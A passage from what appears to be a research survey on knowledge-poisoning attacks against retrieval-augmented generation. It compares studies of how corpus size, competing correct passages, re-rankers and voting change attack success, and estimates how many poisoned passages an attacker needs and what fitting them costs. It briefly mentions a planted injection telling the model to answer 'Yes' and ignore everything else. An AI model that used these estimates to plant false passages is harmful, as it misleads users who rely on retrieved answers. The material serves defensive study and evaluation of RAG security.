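These encoders therefore lost between 29 and 40 percentage points when the corpus grew by a factor of 10,000. This loss is steeper than in the invented example above, and it is for ordinary relevant passages that nobody wrote to match the question. A tailored passage starts higher and should lose less, though how much less depends on its margin. The random filler probably also included some on-topic passages, because Caspari and colleagues set aside only the 100 strongest distractors for each question.

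Other studies report declines ranging from mild to severe. In *As We May Search* (2026), nDCG@10 fell from 0.99 to 0.91 as the corpus grew from 1,000 to 100,000 documents. This measure ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten. *FormBench* (2026) used patents on chemical formulations, where nearly all passages resemble one another. As the number of distractors rose from about 23,000 to 749,000, nDCG@10 fell from 0.50 to 0.24 for OpenAI's large embedding model and from 0.34 to 0.06 for Voyage-3.5. It fell from 0.75 to 0.51 for a model that the researchers had trained further on this kind of text.

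In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) took 32 questions and the 16 documents that answer them from the archive of Wyoming's transport department. They then added other documents from the archive at random until the index had grown from 10,052 chunks to 217,752. With *k* = 10, chunks from those 16 documents filled 83% of the retrieved places at the start and 28% at the end. If those chunks had matched the questions no better than the rest, they would have filled only about 4% at the end, in line with their smaller share of the index. The share of the 16 documents with at least one chunk in the top ten fell less, from 100% to 75%. That share would matter more to an attacker who needs a single place, and the share of places filled would matter more to one who wants to fill the whole context.

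### Growth by unrelated topics

All the models so far assume that each new passage competes independently. *AdaWidth* (2026), which studies how far a retriever can shorten its vectors, replaces *N* in its error bound with a power of *N* that depends on the workload, because correlated documents, duplicates and dense clusters mean that *N* passages are not *N* independent competitors.

The assumption that added passages come from the same distribution as the rest fails most obviously when they cover a different topic. Suppose a billion passages on tax law are added to the corpus of a million passages with a threshold of 0.65. If they came from the same distribution, about 35 of them would enter the top five as they were added. But tax law is further from a question about a lighthouse than the average passage is. If the tax law scores have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.07 (also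 invented), a score of 0.65 is more than seven standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that even one of the billion enters the top five is less than 1 in 2,000.

Real text has less regular tails than that, as the random strings showed. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that do research by searching, enlarged a corpus of about 100,000 documents tenfold with general web text. Two neural retrievers then scored lower because some of the new documents reached the top ranks. Nobody had judged those documents, so they counted as irrelevant even if they were useful, and the measured drop may overstate the real one. BM25 improved, probably because the larger corpus gave it better estimates of how rare each word is. The comparison between retrievers and agents did not change.

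Growth can even make the top results more relevant, and that kind of growth is worse for an attacker. Researchers at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, had noticed that the share of relevant documents among the top results went up when they moved from a random sample of a collection to the whole of it. The whole collection has more relevant documents as well as more irrelevant ones. In *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections*, Madigan, Vardi and Weissman (2003) showed mathematically that the share typically rises in this way, but that for some score distributions it settles at a constant.

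## What happens when researchers enlarge the corpus

Each question-answering dataset comes with its own corpus, so the easiest way to test whether size matters is to run the same attack on several datasets. Zou and colleagues did this in 2024 with Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. For each dataset, they chose 100 target questions with short factual answers, used GPT-4 to write a wrong answer to each, and planted five poisoned passages per question. Google's PaLM 2 then answered each question from the top five results. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on the same three corpora with new target questions and OpenAI's newer GPT-4o-mini.

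| Dataset | Clean passages | Poisoned share of the top five, 2024 | Attack success, 2024 | Poisoned share of the top five, 2025 | Attack success, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% | 96% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89% | 91% | 93% | 81% |

Success rates did not rise or fall steadily with corpus size. In 2024 the attack succeeded most often on the middle-sized corpus and least often on the largest. But with only 100 questions per dataset, the 95% confidence intervals for the largest corpus (84 to 96%) and the smallest (91 to 99%) overlap. The choice of language model and retriever mattered about as much as the choice of corpus. Zou and colleagues tried eight language models, and success ranged from 88 to 97% on Natural Questions and from 89 to 96% on MS MARCO. With PaLM 2 and a different retriever,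 the MS MARCO figure dropped from 91% to 83%.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that the smallest corpus they tested was the hardest to poison. Five other attacks they ran also succeeded more often on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, although the HotpotQA corpus is about twice as large.

Zhang and colleagues think the change of language model is the likely cause of the fall in success rate from 97% to 62% on Natural Questions. Corpus size can't be the cause, because both tests used the same number of clean passages. Retrieval doesn't explain the fall either, since poisoned passages made up 96% of the retrieved passages in both tests. The scoring also changed, from string matching in Zou and colleagues' test to GPT-4o-mini judging each output in Zhang and colleagues' test. When Zou and colleagues checked their Natural Questions results by hand, the success rates for this attack moved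 by no more than 5 points. But Dahal and Xiong found a much larger gap between string matching and a judge on HotpotQA, so the scoring may account for part of the fall.

### Different questions at the same size

Switching datasets changes the questions as well as the corpus. It therefore also changes the false answers, the number of clean passages on each subject and how easily retrieved text can override what the model learned in training.

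Two more datasets in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark give an idea of how much this matters. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and SQuAD consists of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. For each, the researchers added the dataset's own relevant passages to the HotpotQA corpus. The three corpora therefore share almost all their text, and their sizes differ by only 0.4%.

| Dataset | Clean passages | Poisoned share of the top five | Attack success |
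|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 5,243,473 | 96% | 65% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 81% |
| SQuAD | 5,254,287 | 95% | 91% |

Changing the questions moved the success rate by 26 points while the corpus size stayed nearly constant. The spread across the three corpora in the first table was smaller, at 8 points in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Differences between questions could easily hide an effect of size, or could create the appearance of one. To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to keep the same questions and change the corpus.

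### The same questions in a larger corpus

Zou and colleagues ran a second test on a larger corpus, the English Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. They reused the target questions from all three datasets and again planted five passages per question.

| Target questions from | Growth in corpus size | Poisoned share of the top five, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
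|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 7.8-fold | 96%, 95% | 97%, 95% |
| HotpotQA | 4.0-fold | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% |
| MS MARCO | 2.4-fold | 89%, 95% | 91%, 94% |

For the Natural Questions targets, the poison rate fell nearly eightfold and the attack succeeded on two fewer of the 100 questions, a difference well within chance. The MS MARCO targets were slightly easier to attack in the larger corpus. Microsoft gathered the original MS MARCO passages from web pages through its search engine, Bing, and took the questions from Bing's logs, so that corpus probably contains more close matches to the questions than an encyclopaedia does. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the text changed too.

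Planting five poisoned passages per question can also hide small losses caused by corpus growth. If a larger corpus pushes one of the five out of the results, the other four usually still produce the false answer. With only one poisoned passage per question, the attack on that question fails if the score needed to enter the results rises above that passage's score.

### From 100,000 passages to 21 million

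In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested one poisoned passage per question at seven corpus sizes. The targets were 3,452 Natural Questions items with made-up false answers. The attacker had the retriever's parameters, and Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the answers. The hit rate in the table is for the top ten retrieved passages. Judged success is the share of questions for which GPT-4 judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. The last column divides judged success by the hit rate.

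| Clean passages | Poison rate | Hit rate | Judged success | Successes per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% | 0.69 |
| 361 thousand | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% | 0.68 |
| 500 thousand | 0.69% | 83.6% | 56.2% | 0.67 |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% | 0.66 |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% | 0.62 |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% | 0.59 |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 0.56 |

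The poison rate falls about 210-fold from top to bottom, while the hit rate falls 12.2 points and judged success falls 18.3. A 210-fold increase is about 2.3 tenfold steps, so the hit rate falls about 5 points and judged success about 8, on average, each time the corpus grows tenfold.

The hit rate fell 3.6 points as the corpus grew from one million passages to ten million, then another 3.6 points when it roughly doubled to 21 million. The decline may speed up in very large corpora, but the difference could also be noise, because Qian used only 1,500 of the questions for the three largest corpora, which leaves a margin of 2 to 2.5 points either way. If the average slope continued, the hit rate would still be about 64% at 2.1 billion passages, far more than in any of these studies.

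The way Qian built the corpora probably makes the slope look flatter than it would be in a naturally growing collection. Every corpus from 361,000 passages up contains the same core of 361,000, and the larger ones add Wikipedia passages sampled by category. The core includes many "hard negatives", passages that look relevant to one of the questions but don't answer it. Many of the strongest competitors are therefore already there at 361,000, and the passages added later are mostly weaker.

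Qian also kept the ratio of questions to relevant passages roughly the same at every corpus size. With a fixed set of questions, the number of relevant passages per question seems to have barely grown. In a real archive, that number often grows as the archive does, and the hit rate would then fall faster.

The smallest corpus is a cut-down version that Qian built separately, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Without that row, the slopes are slightly steeper, at about 6 points of hit rate and 9 points of judged success for each tenfold increase in corpus size. Qian presents the experiment as a way to see the trend, not as a substitute for a standard evaluation on the full Wikipedia corpus.

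### Why success falls faster than the hit rate

If successes per hit had stayed at 0.69, judged success in the largest corpus would have been about 51%, but it was 41.5%. So about 8 of the 18 points were lost because there were fewer hits, and the other 10 because hits changed the answer less often.

Qian suggests that clean passages weaken the effect of the false claim even when the model reads it. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that an attack works less often with one poisoned passage among the five retrieved than with several. A larger corpus has better clean passages to fill the remaining places, and some of them give the right answer.

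A second possible explanation is that the hit rate counts the top ten passages, while the language model in Qian's standard setup reads only the top five. At 361,000 passages, the poisoned passage was in the top ten for 84.6% of the questions but in the top five for only 76.8%. As the corpus grows, some poisoned passages probably slip from the top five to sixth through tenth place, where they still count as hits although the model never sees them. Qian doesn't report the top-five rate for the other sizes, so we can't tell how much of the decline this explains. Any part it does explain comes from retrieval rather than from the model resisting the false claim better, so retrieval would account for more of the decline than the hit rate suggests.

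### Putting the loss in proportion

Qian's attack also shows that comparing datasets can badly understate the effect of corpus size. When Qian kept the Natural Questions targets and enlarged their corpus from 361,000 passages to ten million, the hit rate fell by 7 points and judged success by 11. On MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, the hit rate was 81.3% and judged success 54.8%. Both figures are only about 3 points below those for the original Natural Questions corpus, so comparing the two datasets misses more than half of the effect.

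A loss of 12 points over a 210-fold increase in corpus size is still modest. Qian tested the same poisoned passages on the 361,000-passage corpus against five retrievers they were not written for, and the average hit rate dropped from 84.6% to 64.7%, so not knowing the retriever lowered it by about 20 points. Adding a re-ranker, a second model that reads the question and each retrieved passage together and reorders the results, lowered the hit rate by 11 points. One small re-ranker could therefore reduce hits nearly as much as 20 million extra passages.

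The result also fits the expectation that corpus growth should affect a passage written for a question less than an ordinary relevant one. Ordinary relevant passages lost about 7 to 10 points per tenfold growth in Caspari and colleagues' tests, while poisoned passages lost about 5 in Qian's. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different encoders and cut-offs (the top 100 and the top ten).

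### A smaller test

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu and colleagues tested smaller corpora, built from HotpotQA, with 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 clean passages. Each corpus contained the passages relevant to 100 target questions and random filler, plus one poisoned passage per question. They report that the success of their own attack varied less with corpus size than that of CorruptRAG-AS, an earlier attack that also needs only one poisoned passage.

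These results are weak evidence about large corpora. The largest of the five corpora holds about 2% of the full HotpotQA collection, and each result comes from a single run. With 100 questions, a success rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way from sampling alone.

Other results in the paper suggest that the real margin of error is wider. Against Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time in the main experiment and 71% in a comparison of retrievers, with the same retriever and stated settings. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs may have drawn different target questions. If repeating an experiment can move the result by 17 points, a 10-point difference between two corpus sizes is weak evidence that size matters.

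In the main experiments, the software kept only the clean passages that each dataset links to the chosen questions, with no random filler. This left 115 to 127 of the 2,681,468 Natural Questions passages. Each question has only one or two linked passages, so the top five results must include other passages, and a poisoned one is often the nearest available. The study's retrieval measure counts any poisoned passage, even one written for a different question.

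The MS MARCO runs in the same paper are more informative about retrieval. The software indexed 9,139 clean passages, about 91 per question, each linked to a target question. ToxicRAG got a poisoned passage into the top five for only 66% of the questions, compared with 100% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Qian's passages reached the top ten for 74% of their targets in a corpus about 2,300 times as large. The attacks, retrievers and cut-offs all differ, but it can evidently be harder to get a poisoned passage retrieved from a corpus of 9,139 passages than from one of 21 million.

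### How many extra passages growth costs

The hit rates above are for one poisoned passage per question. An attacker facing a larger corpus could plant more, and Qian's figures allow a rough estimate of how many would offset the effect of the corpus's growth.

Suppose the attacker wants to get back from the 74.2% hit rate at 21 million passages to the 86.4% at 100,000. If each passage misses independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *m* passages reaches the top ten is

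$$H_m = 1-(1-0.742)^m$$

If passages succeed independently, two give a hit rate of 1 − 0.258², or 93.3%, which is more than enough. At the other extreme, where all the passages for a question succeed or fail together, the hit rate stays at 74.2% however many the attacker plants, and only better passages would raise it.

Another of Qian's experiments shows roughly where the truth lies. With three poisoned passages per question instead of one, the hit rate rose from 84.6% to 94.3%. Independent misses would have given 99.6%, so the misses are partly correlated. To put a number on this, one can ask how many independent passages would have done as well as the three:

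$$(1-0.846)^x = 1-0.943 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 1.5$$

If three passages are also as effective as about 1.5 independent ones in the largest corpus, at least one would reach the top ten for 1 − 0.258^1.53, or about 87%, of the questions. That is just enough to match the hit rate in the smallest corpus, and two passages would probably fall a little short. The estimate assumes that misses are as correlated in the corpus of 21 million passages as in the smaller one, which nobody has checked. They could be more correlated, as they were for Sung and colleagues' short medical questions.

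Judged success is harder to restore. In Qian's experiment, three passages raised it from 57.5% to 69.2%, a smaller gain than independent attempts would have produced. By the same method, three passages in a corpus of 21 million would raise it from 41.5% to about 52%, below the 59.8% that one passage achieved at 100,000. To reach that level, the attacker would need more than three passages, or more persuasive ones. With five passages, Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on at least 94% of the targets in a Wikipedia corpus of the same size, but they used a different language model and measured success by string matching, which is more generous.

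An attacker would need an estimated three or so poisoned passages per question in a corpus of 21 million to match the hit rate of one in a corpus of 100,000, and somewhat more to match its judged success. If the poison rate decided the outcome, the attacker would need 210. The number needed therefore grows much more slowly than the corpus, at least when most of the added text has little to do with the target questions. Attack success fell far more when Zhang and colleagues added only a few passages per question that supported the right answer.

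## Competition near the question, not total size, raises the cost

In a corpus of two million passages, perhaps a few dozen clean passages score close to or above the entry threshold for the Marrow Bay question. These are the question's *local competition*. An operator could delete every other clean passage without changing the answer.

A passage planted alone reaches the top-*k* if fewer than *k* clean passages outscore it (the rank condition). In the normal-curve example, a poisoned passage at 0.80 stayed in the top five until the corpus held about 24 billion passages. Adding five passages about the opening of the light would also push it out of the top five, if each scored above 0.80.

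A close competitor can weaken the attack by taking a place in the top-*k*. If it gives the year 1874, it also gives the model evidence against 1902. A passage about the bay's tides that scores 0.91 can take a place too, but it gives no evidence against 1902.

### Five hundred passages among 2.7 million

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues has the clearest test of local competition. For each of 100 target questions per dataset, they had GPT-4o-mini write five passages supporting the correct answer and added them to the corpus. This took Natural Questions from 2,681,468 passages to 2,681,968, an increase of 0.02%. In a larger version, they added thirty passages per question, an increase of 0.11%. The target questions stayed the same. The table shows the results for PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, in its black-box form.

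| Dataset | Attack success, original corpus | Five correct passages added per question | Thirty added | Retrieval F1, original corpus | Five added | Thirty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
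| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

F1 combines the share of the top five passages that are poisoned with the share of planted passages that the retriever returned. With five planted and five retrieved, the two shares are equal, so F1 is the poisoned share of the top five. On Natural Questions, F1 fell from 96% to 48% and then to 19%.

If the 500 new passages had been random draws from the same distribution as the rest, on average about 0.001 of them would have entered the top five for any given question. Size also can't explain the result because the attack succeeded 81% of the time on the original MS MARCO corpus, which is more than three times as large as the expanded Natural Questions corpus. Success fell by 51 points here when the corpus grew by 0.02%, compared with an 18-point fall in judged success in Qian's tests when the corpus grew 210-fold.

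The attack still lowered accuracy in the expanded corpus. With five extra passages for each Natural Questions target, the system answered 98% of the targets correctly without poison and 65% with it. When poisoned, it gave the attacker's answer to 11% of the targets and neither the correct answer nor the attacker's to about a quarter.

These numbers probably overstate the protection that ordinary coverage provides, because Zhang and colleagues began every correct passage with the target question to bring the passage closer to it. This assumes the defender knows the question word for word. An operator might prepare such passages for a list of common customer questions, but not for a question nobody foresaw. Five ordinary articles about the Marrow Bay light would not open with the user's question, and most would score lower than passages that do.

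Qian cites the benchmark as finding that "expanded corpora reduce attack effectiveness", and calls this broadly consistent with his own finding that attacks weaken as the corpus grows. The two results point the same way, but the benchmark's expansions barely changed the size of the corpus. An operator who attributed the benchmark's result to size might add a million unrelated documents for protection, when the protection would come from five hundred documents relevant to the targeted question.

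### The poison rate near the question

A simple model predicts the retrieval figures quite well. Suppose *m* poisoned passages and *c* correct ones all outscore the rest of the corpus, and the retriever can't tell the two groups apart, so they rank in random order. If *m* + *c* is at least *k*, the poisoned share of the top-*k* is on average

$$\frac{m}{m+c}$$

For five poisoned passages, the model predicts 50% against five correct passages and 14% against thirty. The averages across the five datasets are 50% and 20%. PoisonedRAG's passages and the added correct ones are therefore nearly interchangeable for the retriever, with a slight edge for the poisoned ones when there are thirty correct passages.

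The fraction is a poison rate, but one that counts only the passages matching the question closely. To hold half the places, the attacker needs as many poisoned passages as there are correct ones, so thirty correct passages call for thirty poisoned. Getting just one poisoned passage into the top-*k* is cheaper. In the same model, the chance is

$$1-\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{c+m}{k}$$

With thirty correct passages and *k* = 5, a single poisoned passage gets retrieved 16% of the time. With five poisoned passages, at least one gets retrieved 56% of the time, and the attacker would need seventeen to reach 90%. The benchmark doesn't include runs with more than five poisoned passages, so these figures are predictions.

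The model fails for attacks whose passages match the question less closely than the correct ones do. Lu and colleagues used the single-passage attack CorruptRAG-AS as a comparison, though in the benchmark it too planted five passages per question. Its passages filled 86% of the places in the original Natural Questions corpus. Adding five correct passages per question reduced that share to 7%, and adding thirty reduced it to 0% after rounding. More passages of the same quality would help such an attacker little, because nearly all of them would fall below the threshold.

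### One corpus, two kinds of request

Local competition can also vary while the corpus stays the same. In *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026) tested a system that designs proteins from written requests. The system first retrieves 16 records, each pairing a text description with a protein. The researchers inserted a single record written with the request in mind and checked whether it was among the 16 retrieved.

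A single inserted record was retrieved for 97% of requests written as free text but for only 58% of requests that followed a template.

A likely reason is that many clean records also have formulaic descriptions. A templated request then resembles many of them about equally well, and if 16 of them outscore the inserted record, it isn't retrieved. A free-text request closely resembles few clean records, so a record written to match it faces little competition. The two sets of requests may also differ in other ways, such as how specific they are, so this isn't a controlled test of competition. It does show that an operator can't judge from corpus size alone how easily one inserted record will be retrieved.

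### How many of the places must be poisoned

When correct passages also reach the model, the attacker has to get poisoned passages retrieved and get the model to base its answer on them instead of the correct ones. Researchers disagree about how many poisoned passages this takes.

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the CorruptRAG attacks, which plant one passage per question. They argue that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned passages outnumber the correct-answer passages in the top-*k*, which requires planting more passages and makes the attack easier to detect, whereas CorruptRAG can succeed with one. The first author, Baolei Zhang, is also the first author of the benchmark.

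Their own results don't support the first half of that claim as they word it, because PoisonedRAG clearly doesn't need a majority of the retrieved passages. With *k* = 5 and only one poisoned passage per question, it still succeeded on 69% of the Natural Questions targets when GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. Across three datasets and four OpenAI models, its success rate ranged from 52% to 83%, compared with 84% to 98% for the two CorruptRAG variants.

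A lone poisoned passage may rarely have competed with many correct ones, though. In the CorruptRAG paper's count for 50 Natural Questions items, most had fewer than three correct-answer passages in the clean top five. In the benchmark's similar count, most questions had only one. The poisoned passage therefore often competed with one correct passage and three that didn't settle the question.

The majority account fits much better when correct passages are plentiful. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages per question to the corpus and raised *k* to ten, still with one poisoned passage:

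| Attack | Natural Questions, before and after | HotpotQA, before and after | MS MARCO, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 69%, 14% | 83%, 1% | 69%, 17% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97%, 80% | 98%, 74% | 92%, 72% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95%, 81% | 97%, 74% | 96%, 77% |

The "before" figures match the earlier runs with *k* = 5, so both *k* and the number of clean passages changed. Adding five clean passages can push the old fifth-best clean score down to tenth place at most. With *k* = 10, the score needed for retrieval is therefore no higher than before, and any poisoned passage that was retrieved before should still be retrieved. PoisonedRAG's collapse must then come almost entirely from how the model uses the passages it reads, which now include up to five more correct ones.

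CorruptRAG held up far better in that test, but not in the benchmark. After the researchers added five correct passages per question, CorruptRAG-AS succeeded on only 14% of the Natural Questions targets and CorruptRAG-AK on 50%. With thirty added, the figures were 0% and 20%. The benchmark kept *k* at 5, and its correct passages began with the target question, so they displaced poisoned ones from the top five. CorruptRAG-AK's share of those places fell from 95% to 40% with five added and 17% with thirty, which shows that close competition can keep out even a persuasive passage.

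PoisonedRAG may fail even when poisoned passages fill most of the top five places. In the original Natural Questions corpus, where they filled nearly all of those places, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. If five correct passages are added and rank in random order with five poisoned ones, the poisoned passages take at least three of the top five places for half the questions. The attack would then succeed about 31% of the time if a bare majority worked as well as near-total control and a minority never worked. The benchmark result was 11%. The same calculation predicts about 40% for HotpotQA, where the result was 20%, and about 33% for BoolQ, where it was 35%. The prediction is crude because some questions are much easier to poison than others, but it suggests that two clear correct passages often beat three poisoned ones.

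This also helps to explain an apparent conflict with Zou and colleagues, who got the false answer 76% of the time with two poisoned passages among five. The other three places in their test went to ordinary clean passages, many of which probably didn't contain the answer. So the number of poisoned places matters less than how many of the others hold the correct answer. (Their scoring was also more generous, and they used a different model.)

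The effect of *k* depends on coverage for the same reason. In the original Natural Questions corpus, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks stayed effective as *k* rose, because the extra passages retrieved were mostly irrelevant. In the expanded corpora, a larger *k* brought in more poisoned passages but also more correct ones, so most attacks did not succeed more often. The exceptions were the two CorruptRAG attacks, which succeeded more often with a larger *k* when each question had five added passages.

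### A second copy of the same corpus

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested what happens when a system searches two databases instead of one. They ran all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of *k*, three database arrangements, two language models and four ways of splitting documents into chunks. The questions were 100 hand-picked pairs, matched between HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

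The second database was a copy of the first, so it doubled the number of clean passages without adding any new topic. The attacker poisoned only one database in one arrangement and both in another. The researchers then used a regression to estimate the average effect of each choice on the success rate, across all the other settings. The table shows the five largest effects.

| Change to the system | Average change in attack success |
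|---|---|
| Language model: gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 points |
| Retriever: graph-based instead of BM25 | −14.3 points |
| Retriever: neural vectors instead of BM25 | −7.3 points |
| Poison in two databases instead of one | +6.2 points |
| Two databases instead of one | −4.4 points |

Adding a second, clean database lowered attack success by 4.4 points. When the attacker poisoned that database as well, success rose by 6.2 points, to 1.8 points above its original level. This small net change is about what the local poison rate predicts, because doubling both the clean and the poisoned passages leaves their ratio unchanged.

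Adding a clean copy of the database helped little compared with the benchmark's expansions, although it pushed the poisoned passage down the ranking by 1.7 places on average. The difference is probably due to what the added passages contain, since a copy only repeats what the first database already had. If none of the passages near the question gave the right answer, copying them adds no evidence against the false one.

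Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the share of cases with a poisoned passage in the results by 9.2 points. The average effect on attack success was too small to be listed, which means it was less than 4.4 points in either direction. However, the effect of retrieval depth varied strongly with the dataset and retriever, and retrieving more passages often raised attack success when retrieval was weaker.

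### Raising the cost at a fixed size

An operator can also make the attack harder without adding passages. Qian tested several defences on the Natural Questions corpus of 361,000 passages, with one poisoned passage per question. They included a re-ranker, combined word and vector matching, and voting, in which the language model answers the question once from each retrieved passage and the system returns the most common answer.

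| Defence | Hit rate, top ten | Judged success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Word matching combined with vectors | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Re-ranker | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Word matching, vectors and re-ranker | 67.3% | 41.5% |
| Voting over five passages | 84.6% | 38.2% |
| Voting over ten passages | 84.6% | 31.4% |
| All of these, voting over five | 67.3% | 25.6% |
| All of these, voting over ten | 67.3% | 21.3% |

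Combining word matching, vectors and a re-ranker cut judged success to 41.5%. In the corpus-size experiment, the undefended system fell to that figure only at 21 million passages, 58 times as many. The re-ranker in the table is small, with 22 million parameters. Two larger re-rankers reduced the hit rate further, to between 68% and 69%, but took longer to run.

A re-ranker changes the scores, which shifts both the threshold and the poisoned passage's position relative to it. An attacker can adapt by writing passages that also suit the re-ranker. When Qian tried this, the hit rate recovered from 73.2% to 79.4% and judged success from 46.8% to 51.2%, but the time needed to optimise each passage rose from 15 minutes to 42. Against word matching, vectors and re-ranking combined, the adapted attack took 51 minutes per passage and recovered less, reaching a judged success of 44.1%. This defence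 therefore increases the time needed for each passage rather than the number of passages. The attacker in these tests optimised against the same type of small re-ranker that the defender used, and Qian did not test adapted attacks on larger ones.

Voting changes how many poisoned passages the attacker needs among those retrieved, but not the hit rate. If *c* of the retrieved passages each lead the model to the right answer, the attacker needs *c* + 1 passages that each lead it to the false one. The number of poisoned passages needed therefore depends directly on how well the corpus covers the question.

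With one poisoned passage and five votes, an attacker can't get more than half the votes, yet the attack still succeeded 38.2% of the time. The clean passages must often have produced different answers or none, so very few votes were enough to win. Voting over ten passages lowered the attack's success rate further, probably because it added more passages with the right answer. Voting over five passages took five times as long as producing a single answer, and voting over ten took ten times as long.

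RobustRAG, a related defence in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, also has the model answer from each passage separately, but then builds a final answer from the keywords in those responses. On the original Natural Questions corpus, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 31%. Poisoned passages made up 96% of those retrieved in that test, so correct passages can't have outvoted them. Reading passages one at a time seems to weaken the attack in some other way, perhaps because the model no longer sees several false passages that agree.

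### Which kind of growth a question gets

Adding passages on new topics to a corpus barely changes which passages compete to be retrieved for an existing question, so poisoning the answer remains about as hard as before. The attack becomes harder when the added passages address the same question, most of all when they give the correct answer in different words from the passages already there.

Most real corpora grow in both ways at once, and the mix depends on the question. Suppose an archive of two million passages becomes a web crawl of two billion. The number of passages that give the opening year of the Marrow Bay light might grow from three to five, while the number that give the year the *Titanic* sank might grow a thousandfold. An attacker who wanted half the places for the *Titanic* question would then need about a thousand times as many passages, if the correct ones matched the question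 as well as the poisoned ones did. For a question like that, the poison rate in the whole corpus would be a fair guide to how many passages the attacker needs.

None of these studies compares popular questions with obscure ones. The nearest evidence is the two counts of correct passages in the top five, and both suggest that few passages may answer even the questions people really ask. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, yet its corpus often supplied only one or two passages with the answer. That corpus is an encyclopaedia, which may state each fact in only a few places, so the web could well have more passages that answer the same questions. The CorruptRAG count also covers only 50 questions.

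A language model's training can also protect popular questions. Qian found that the model sometimes ignored the poisoned passage when the question was about a well-known constant, such as the speed of light, because it had already learned the right value. This accounted for about 18% of the cases in which his attack failed to get the false answer endorsed. A model has probably learned too little about Marrow Bay for training to protect questions about it.

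Attackers who can choose among several questions will find it easiest to poison the answers to those that few passages cover. Adding new topics to the corpus creates more such questions, because each new topic brings details that only one or two passages mention.

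## Why the attacker must know the question

An attacker who targets one question that few documents cover can ignore all other questions, but misleading a system's users more widely requires planting separate passages for each question. The table shows the totals at five passages per question.

| Target questions | Passages planted | Share of a corpus with 2.7 million clean passages | Share of a corpus with 21 million |
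|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| 100 | 500 | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The number of poisoned passages depends on the list of target questions, so it is the same for both corpora. It grows with the corpus if the attacker instead wants to poison the answers to a fixed share of all the questions the corpus can answer. Suppose each clean passage answers one question that no other clean passage answers, and the attacker wants to poison the answers to 1% of those questions. At five poisoned passages per question, the attacker needs five for every hundred clean passages. A corpus ten times as large takes ten times as many poisoned passages. The poison rate is the right measure for this attacker because it stays at about 4.8% whatever the size of the corpus.

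### Text that fits no question

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested planted text that wasn't written for the question. The text was a command telling the model to answer "Yes" and ignore everything else. They tried it on 100 questions from each of 11 standard collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and it never reached the top five results.

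A command is unrelated to every question, so this test is weak evidence about false statements on the right subject. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) came closer to that case by adding ten copies of an advertisement for an invented phone to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting real brands. Although the advertisement was on topic, it never reached the top ten for the test questions about buying a phone. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the retriever did return about half of the plain false statements, but those addressed a known question.

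When Chang and colleagues fitted one text to each question, it reached the top five almost every time on most collections, though MS MARCO was among the harder ones. Success did not correlate with corpus size, but it depended on the score of the fifth-best clean document, which is the entry threshold for *k* = 5. On MS MARCO, this score averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 where it failed.

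The fitting cost as little as $0.21 per question with a commercial encoder. At that price, 10,000 questions would cost $2,100, so getting 10,000 texts into the corpus is probably the larger obstacle.

### Why one passage can't be close to every question

An attacker could save passages by making each one serve several questions. To see how far this can go, take *M* questions and one passage, all as vectors of length 1, and let $\bar q$ be the average of the question vectors. The passage's average cosine with the questions is then

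$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p\cdot q_i \;=\; p\cdot\bar q \;\le\; \|\bar q\|$$

The passage reaches this limit when it points in the same direction as $\bar q$. Ben-Tov and Sharif derive the same target for a group of questions, as do Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*. If every two questions have the same cosine *c* with each other, the limit is

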